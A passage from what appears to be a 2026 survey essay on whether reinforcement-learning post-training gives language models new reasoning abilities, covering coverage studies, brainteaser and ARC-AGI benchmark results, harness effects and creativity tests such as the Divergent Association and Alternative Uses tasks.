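| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but they are averages over eight attempts and do not measure coverage. A model that could already solve the chains occasionally would show the same improvement if it became more reliable.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Wang and colleagues got their result by training on separate skills alone, but their combined problems repeated one kind of operation in a given order, which is easier than choosing which theorem to use and when.

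How the parts fit together also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models handle larger sets of numbers and arrangements they hadn't practised. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with expressions that have most of the calculation on the right, such as a − (b × (c − d)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

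### Longer training and help from a teacher

Short training runs may end before a model has had time to find anything new. ProRL trained a small model by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, it suggested that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and ended before real exploration could begin. ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss of coverage, which fits Wu and colleagues' mixed results for its model. Longer training can evidently help a model solve some kinds of problem while making it lose the ability to solve others.

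A curriculum is a more direct way to deal with problems that a model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights in three rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. They sampled 256 answers to every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed.
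2. They took between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or never, and trained it on solutions written by a teacher model.
3. They ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that included hard ones but left enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models had together left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others, which left 350 unsolved. More than half of those 38 losses came from the Llama model.

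This is good evidence that coverage can grow, but not all of the growth can be attributed to reinforcement learning. The models also learned from the teacher's solutions, which they hadn't produced themselves, and imitation alone can increase coverage. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with training on the teacher's solutions alone, so their results don't show how much reinforcement learning added.

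The starting scores also have problems. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that a model also called Qwen3-8B scored 80% with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off. Differences in model version or answer-length limits might explain the discrepancy, but a model that starts far below its real ability can easily make large gains. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published test scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, while the problem count gives 86, so that model may have improved less than the count suggests.

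The effect of reinforcement learning on coverage depends a lot on the model. On AIME 2025, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On MATH500, ordinary RLVR lowered the Llama model's score from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

### Problems that need a different method

Doing more steps, or chaining familiar ones, is quite different from seeing a problem in a new way. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to test both abilities in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 problem generators for areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, and paired training problems with test problems in three ways loosely based on Boden's kinds of creativity.

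Exploratory tests use the same method on a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. Compositional tests require combining two methods learned separately. After practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, a model might have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

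Transformative tests make the method practised in training a poor choice. A training problem asks how many five-letter words we can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, and the natural method is to go through the cases by the number of c's. The test problem asks for words of n letters made from a, b and c, with n − 1 copies of each available. Going through the cases takes longer as n grows. Counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting those that repeat one letter n times is much easier. There are only three such words, one for each letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

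Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on the practice problems. The models improved notably on exploratory tests, although the gains levelled off as problems became more complex. They improved only a little on compositional tests and hardly at all on transformative ones.

The weak compositional results come from different tasks than those Wang and colleagues used, so they do not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a solver could handle by applying one skill after the other. Making each step more reliable helps more when the problem dictates the order of the steps than when the solver has to work out how the skills fit together.

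Of these experiments, the transformative one comes closest to testing insight, and its result counts against the idea that practice alone will supply it. It shows that narrow practice doesn't teach a model when to abandon the method it has practised. Subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick, so the models probably knew it from their training text. But RLVR had just rewarded them for a different method, which made them more likely to use that method. Training on many kinds of problems, including some that reward a change of approach, might produce a different result.

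### What changes inside the model

*Thinking Sparks!* looks for new skills inside the models. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Park, Jeong and Kang compared which heads were important for mathematical problems before and after training. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they trained in two ways on the same collection of problems.

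When the model imitated written solutions, many additional heads became active. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained active until the end. Under GRPO, far fewer heads changed, and they switched on and off as the reward rose and fell. Only a small set remained active at the end. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing pathways, while imitation adds new ones. This fits the finding that imitation can increase coverage where RLVR doesn't.

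The pattern was less clear in a small Llama model, where GRPO activated many more heads after 500 steps. Park, Jeong and Kang suggest that this model had more to learn because it started out weaker at mathematics, though they call this only a correlation. If they are right, reinforcement learning builds more new skills when the base model starts with fewer.

Tests that switched heads off gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, removing the newly active heads lowered its AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%, or about three problems out of 30. In the version with 7 billion weights, the same change raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. So a head that becomes active during training isn't necessarily useful. Even clear evidence that GRPO only tunes old pathways wouldn't settle the dispute, because using those pathways better could improve individual steps enough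 for the model to complete a solution it never could before.

### Small open models and unpublished training runs

The experiments for and against new skills conflict less than the conclusions people draw from them. RLVR often reduces coverage, but it can also make a model so reliable at each step that it routinely completes solutions it would almost never have completed before. If the model can't combine the steps at all, a few worked examples may be enough to get it started.

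None of this shows a model which new description of a problem to try. On the cut chessboard, better counting and more careful logic would help a model finish the argument once it had thought of using the squares' colours. Whether it thinks of them depends on what it has read and whether a similar idea ever earned it a reward.

These conclusions come from models much smaller than the ones that matter most. Wen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is expensive, so most published studies have used models with at most 32 billion weights. Their own training run took over two weeks on 32 processors and still did not reach the accuracy the original developers had reported. Leading laboratories train larger models on more varied problems and publish few of the details.

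Greater scale could favour either side. Reinforcement learning might add less to a larger base model, which already knows more. But small improvements in accuracy per step matter more when solutions are long. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 200 attempts, while at 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time. If laboratories' models are already that reliable, a little more training could enable them to solve whole new classes of problems.

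A laboratory could check this by sampling its base model and its trained model many times on new problems and publishing which problems each model solved. This might not be enough for the longest solutions, because a base model that gets each of 50 steps right half the time would need about a quadrillion attempts to get them all right once. Nobody could find out by sampling whether the base model could already produce such a solution.

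## How reasoning models do on unfamiliar puzzles

In the OMEGA experiments, models trained on one method hardly improved on problems that needed a different one. But those models were small and had just been through narrow training. To test whether leading reasoning models switch methods when a familiar one fails, researchers give them puzzles they are unlikely to have seen, or puzzles that make the obvious method slow.

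### Insight and brute force on brainteasers

Most tests of models count right answers. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, also looked at how models reached them. They took the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website, and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 478. The puzzles need little specialised knowledge. Many have both a short solution that requires an insight and a long one that relies on trying possibilities.

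Han and colleagues defined a creative solution as one that reframes the problem or finds a shortcut, and brute force as working through the options until one fits. They used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, to compare every solution with the published human one and classify whether it used brute force.

In one puzzle, Sue and Sandy each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have the same amount. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. How much does each have?

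The statements about giving money mean that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy. o3 worked this out, but then checked possible values until one fitted. When the researchers told it to avoid brute force, it turned the moving digit into algebra. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, the first is d, and the rest form the number R. Then Sue has d × 10^(n−1) + R and Sandy has 10R + d. The 7/5 ratio gives

R = d × (5 × 10^(n−1) − 7) / 65

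The part in brackets is never a multiple of 5, so d must be 5. The part in brackets must also be a multiple of 13, which happens only when n = 6 for amounts of up to six digits. So R is 38,461, Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. o3 could take the insightful step, but did so only when someone discouraged the alternative.

The table shows how often o3 judged that each model had used brute force. The "helped" columns are for a prompt that demanded rigorous reasoning and included a hint about the puzzle.

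| Model | Maths puzzles solved, no help | Brute force, maths | Maths, helped | Brute force, logic | Logic, helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8% | 20.0% | 14.4% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 24.1% | 17.4% | 21.2% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0% | 40.8% | 35.6% | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion weights | 42.4% | 33.6% | 32.4% | 30.4% | 25.6% |
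| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 41.2% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17.2% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 22.8% | 26.8% |

R1, a reasoning model, used brute force about half as often as V3, which comes from the same base model. This may be because reasoning models are more insightful, or only because their trial and error is less visible. They do most of their work in the chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't show to users of o3, and Han and colleagues mention that R1 often presented only its final answer. A model that tried hundreds of cases in its chain of thought and then wrote up a neat argument would count as creative.

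On the mathematics puzzles, the published human solutions used brute force about as often as o3 did (11% versus 13%). On the logic puzzles, they used it about half as often as o3. But people who post a puzzle usually know the trick already, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary solver uses brute force.

Hints alone raised accuracy modestly, from 79.6% to 82.8% for o3 on mathematics and from 66.8% to 72.4% for R1. On the 50 hardest mathematics puzzles, hints didn't increase the number that either model solved. A missing insight evidently wasn't the only obstacle, as in the nine-dot problem.

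The models also made poor use of clues in the puzzles themselves. In one puzzle, the solver has to find a six-digit number, and a long clue describes the sum of that number and five rearrangements of it, which together are the number's six rotations. Each digit therefore appears once in every position, so the sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts from this observation, which quickly narrows the possibilities. o3 left the clue until last, then wrote out all six numbers and added them up. Han and colleagues suspect that it ranked the clues by length and saved the longest for the end.

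They also found that models used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solution they couldn't summarise accurately, so models may use it partly because the insight is beyond their ability. Models did worst on pattern-spotting puzzles, although Braingle's users rated these about as difficult as the others.

Another experiment tested whether models can recognise a good solution. The researchers took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong, presented its flawed solution as the official one, and asked models to correct the human solution to match. More than 60% of the time, the models accepted that the human solution was wrong, although it was correct. This is a problem for the business-as-usual approach of knowledge, search and checking, because a model so easily misled is poor at checking its own ideas.

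### Altered and enlarged versions of known problems

Another way to test whether a model is following a routine is to change a familiar problem. In October 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which swaps new names and numbers into the GSM8K school math problems. The models of the time did worse even when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant detail, with accuracy falling by up to 65%. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy picked over three days, and some models subtracted five that were described as smaller than average.

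Apple's best-known study of this kind followed in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, enlarged puzzles step by step and compared reasoning models with similar models that didn't write long chains of thought, such as R1 with V3. They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
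- In checker jumping, two sets of checkers have to change places.
- In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.
- In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

On the smallest versions of the puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized versions, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that long chains of thought delay the collapse but don't remove the underlying limitation.

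However, a model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 and ten take 1,023. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the seven-disc puzzle in 28% of its attempts and the ten-disc puzzle in about one attempt in 30,000.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, raised other objections. Some puzzles had answers too long for the models to write out. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens per move is over 300,000 tokens. Others had no solution, such as getting six pairs of people across in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring program counted every failure as an error. The comment proposes that researchers check that puzzles are solvable and accept other forms of answer, such as a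 program. Such a program can move ten discs by moving the top nine out of the way, moving the largest, and putting the nine back on top. It moves the nine by the same rule, so a few lines of code produce every move.

These objections don't account for every failure. Shojaee and colleagues reported that one model nearly always solved five-disc towers, which take 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Its training text probably contained far more towers than river crossings. This supports the suspicion that models of that time relied on familiar solutions, but the complete collapse on large puzzles is much weaker evidence of that.

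The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of insight, because someone who knows the rule only has to apply it carefully. Metcalfe and Wiebe used a similar disc puzzle as an example of a problem that people solve without insight.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one learns to do more. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue had almost no intelligence, since it couldn't learn even a simple new game.

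Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. The solver sees two to six pairs of input and output grids, and has to work out the unstated rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

Suppose a red cell starts two rows above the bottom of its grid and ends up on the bottom row. The rule might be "move down two" or "fall to the bottom". If a blue cell in the next pair falls five rows to the bottom, only the second rule fits both pairs. Each task has a different rule, so remembering the answer to another task doesn't help, though a solver who has seen many such tasks may know what kinds of rule to expect.

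According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. That year, a contest offering $600,000 for passing 85% attracted over 1,430 teams. The highest score was 55.5%, and some entrants used test-time training. In 2025 the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the winner scored 24%. The best systems proposed a solution, checked it against the examples, revised it and repeated.

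Even a program without a neural network can make some progress this way. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe one that searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by built-in pattern-matchers. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. Its method is close to Kaplan and Simon's account of insight as a search for a better description guided by rules of thumb, though this simple version of the search failed on most of the tasks.

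Large reasoning models have since come close to perfect scores on both tests. As of November 2026, *Results*, from ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles with small video games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview version, in which each game had eight to ten levels and every level introduced something new, so a player who has worked out how a game behaves may have to revise that understanding several times. Of all the ARC tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring whether a solver gives up a description that has stopped working.

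The preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, so a program could rank well by trying everything. The full version compares the number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The best scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, even though humans can solve all of them.

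Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

Good scores on the grid puzzles don't guarantee good scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are grid puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same three tests. Inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is evidently easier for models than finding out what to look for.

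### How much the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores come from running the same model in different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, carries forward notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long histories instead of dropping them.

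| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off in OpenAI's setup than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup.

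An experiment OpenAI ran in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain this. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol could see most of its past moves but not the reasons for them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

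The standard harness leaves a model with only its own notes to rely on, much like Gwern's amnesiac. Thinking hard helps such a player reconstruct the game from the notes. A player that remembers the game needs to think much less before each move, which may be why reasoning effort made so little difference in the adapter.

So a large part of the flexibility comes from keeping an understanding of the game and building on it over hundreds of moves. This weakens the argument that models can't learn something new because their weights are frozen. Astra learned games it had never played when it had a good record of its own work, and neither harness is described as changing the weights. Astra may still need more than such a record for problems that take months.

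A harness alone isn't enough, though. With similar help, Sol scored less than 40% and Astra nearly 100%. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the official 30%. If that figure holds up on games the developers had not seen, much of the ability already existed in July.

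Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for ranking models and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The test's purpose supports this preference, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to require, and a harness that manages memory does part of the task for the model. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers didn't have to decide after every move what to write down before they forgot it.

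### How Astra played

ARC Prize looked at Astra's notes as well as its scores. The model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they behaved and what it planned to do. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command identifies a coloured mechanism and the second gives its new length. Without instructions, Astra changed how it represented each game, turning a picture of coloured cells into a short description that it could reason about.

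It's less clear that Astra replaces a description that fails. In a separate setup where it could write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program for finding a path through the maze, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. This is sensible engineering, but it extends a description rather than abandoning one, which is what someone does when they stop placing dominoes and start counting colours.

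At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything in the game. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game plays about as efficiently as people do. This pattern could come from sudden understanding, as in an "aha" moment, or from long deliberation, because the score counts only actions in the game. A model could consider and reject hundreds of theories in its chain of thought without lowering its score.

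### Chollet's conclusion and the limits of the scores

Chollet used to think that language models couldn't get this far. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* describes an older podcast in which Chollet called them a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. But ARC Prize's post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI.

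ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games cover a small part of that. They have fixed rules and goals set in advance. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has no preset goal. Wolf and Hassabis say models lack something close to this, and we can't tell from ARC-AGI-3 whether they are right.

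The scores also leave out cost. Astra needs less experience of a game than people do, but far more money and energy. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and its 62.7% run about $26,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the cheaper run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

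Practice before the test is a harder problem for Chollet's definition. The number of actions measures how much experience a model needs within a game, not how many similar games it played in training. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising them, but its developer can still build thousands of similar ones. Cognizant's small model, with 75 million weights, shows how much such practice can achieve. It trained only on ARC puzzles, for about four hours on a single processor, and solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with two attempts at each. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so becoming good at one family of puzzles had not made it good at unfamiliar puzzles in general.

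Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 comes from practice of this kind. If most of it does, models should have improved much less at other demanding work than at the games, and one comparison suggests they did. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of coding tasks, and that users complained that it kept repeating the same steps during long jobs.

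## How original and varied models' ideas are

Researchers now give models the creativity tests that psychologists give people. Unlike the brainteasers, grids and games, these tests have no single correct answer.

### What the standard tests measure

In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten words that are as different from each other as possible in meaning and use. "Volcano, spoon, treaty" would be a better start than "dog, cat, horse". A program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, which it estimates from a large body of text.

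The Alternative Uses Task involves thinking of unusual uses for an ordinary object. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), for example, uses a rope. Many people would think of tying up a boat with it, but fewer would think of dipping it in paint to print patterns. Human judges or a trained program rate how original the answers are.

Both tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, which is only one part of creativity. *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites an analysis that found a correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures of creativity, so divergent thinking accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people on those measures.

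A high score doesn't necessarily show insight, because neither test includes a problem that the solver has to see in a new way. The word task rewards only the distance between words, so a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would presumably do well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that novelty alone isn't enough for creativity. The tests are also easier for models than for people, because people have to remember their earlier answers while they look for new ones, whereas a model has them in its input. *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have often seen the standard test items in training.

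### Scores from 2023 to 2025

Haase and colleagues gave both tests to 14 models in February and March 2025. On the word task, the models on average did better than 60% of people. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and an early version of Grok beat about 80%, but a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat only 23%. On the uses task, every model beat the average person, with averages ranging from the 66th to the 78th percentile.

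Only three of the models' 1,061 results on the uses task reached the top 10% of human scores. The models' scores averaged about the 71st percentile with a standard deviation of 10, so the 90th percentile was nearly two standard deviations above their average. The models were reliably quite good, and their scores varied much less than people's.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative since 2023. On the word task, GPT-4o did clearly worse than other researchers had reported for GPT-4 two years earlier. But these are two different models from one company, so comparing them can't show what happened across the field. On the uses task, the average originality score rose from 3.22 to 3.67, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But the comparison used only five objects, so a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

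They suggest that developers' efforts to stop models making things up may also have suppressed loose associations. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that changes to models' weights that raised scores on the word task also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about three percentage points.

The same model can also score very differently from one run to the next. Haase and colleagues ran the word task 100 times on each model with the same prompt. GPT-4.5 beat the average person 94 times and fell short six times, and results across all models ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. Naming the test in the prompt raised the average from the 53rd percentile to the 60th. A single run can therefore give a misleading picture of how well a model usually does.

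### How similar the answers are

Ideas can be similar even when their scores vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each from every model.

To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity ranges from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time,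 most of them compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures should not be judged against the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but they share a topic, a style and roughly a length. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs like this in the original data and found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20% to 32% of the pairs above 0.8. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested.

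Schaeffer and colleagues counted the ideas directly by having a model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% compared time to a river, as did 81% of new answers from 15 more recent models. The remaining answers contained dozens of other comparisons, though many of these came from models that replied with a list of metaphors instead of one.

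People might be just as repetitive, since "time is a river" is an ancient metaphor. Neither team compared models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect submissions from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Repetition makes sampling many answers less useful, but it doesn't rule out unusual ideas. At the rate in the original data, about five of every 50 metaphors would not involve a river. Prompts can help a little. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% when the prompt asked for originality or told the model to write as a poet with startling imagery. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

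### Choosing the punchline first

Repetition may come partly from how models are trained. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that training a model to predict the next token discourages it from planning a leap of thought. They start with the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever made up the joke probably thought of "sneakers" first and then noticed that it connects shoes with spies.

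Their simplest task keeps only this structure. Each "parent" symbol has a set of "children", and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The natural method is to pick a parent and then any two of its children.

A model trained to predict the next token tends to learn a shortcut instead. When it has to predict the parent, it has already seen both children in the training example, so it only has to look up the parent they share. This works so well that training doesn't push the model to choose the parent before it starts writing. It then has to learn to predict the second child from the first by memorising which children go together.

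Learning which children can follow each other takes far more data than learning each child's parent. With 10 parents and 20 children each, the natural method requires learning 200 links between parent and child, while there are 3,800 ordered pairs of children with the same parent. The model can eventually learn these pairs too, so Nagarajan and colleagues claim only that next-token training is inefficient. If the examples put the parent first, the task no longer requires the leap of choosing a parent before writing it.

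They scored a model by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Models trained on the next token failed mostly by repeating training examples. The researchers tried three remedies:

- In teacherless training, the model has to predict the whole sequence at once, without seeing the earlier tokens, so the shortcut isn't available. On this task and a similar one, it raised the score of a model with 2 billion weights almost fivefold. The gains were much smaller or absent in small models.
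- Diffusion models start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds. They scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size.
- In seed-conditioning, each training example begins with a meaningless random string, and the model gets a new string when it writes. The model then produced varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why this works.

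The tasks are tiny, and success on them may not carry over to real writing. Teacherless training made larger models' news summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every collection of articles.

A reasoning model could also avoid the problem by writing "sneakers" in its chain of thought, working backwards to shoes and spies, and then telling the joke in the usual order. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, but they doubt that writing out thoughts is an efficient way to find original ideas, because a model might have to list an enormous number of candidates.

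### Research ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas for new projects and to review ideas without knowing who had written them. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility wasn't statistically significant (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026).

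A proposal can seem original and still produce weak research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

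| Rating | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every rating. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the model's early lead was misleading, but weaker evidence that its ideas were worse.

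Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. The papers let reviewers see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. The model had also proposed ambitious studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation in six projects. Leaving those six out didn't change the result. The fall in novelty is odd, because the researchers weren't allowed to change the central method. Perhaps the proposals had made familiar methods sound newer than they were.

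All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the generated ones came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Nobody seems to have published an equally thorough test of a reasoning model's ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) includes a small check with newer models, in which an expert compared 30 generated ideas with ideas already known to be novel and judged none of the generated ones novel. But only one expert took part, and the researchers had picked 25 of the 30 pairs because Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, had wrongly preferred the generated idea.

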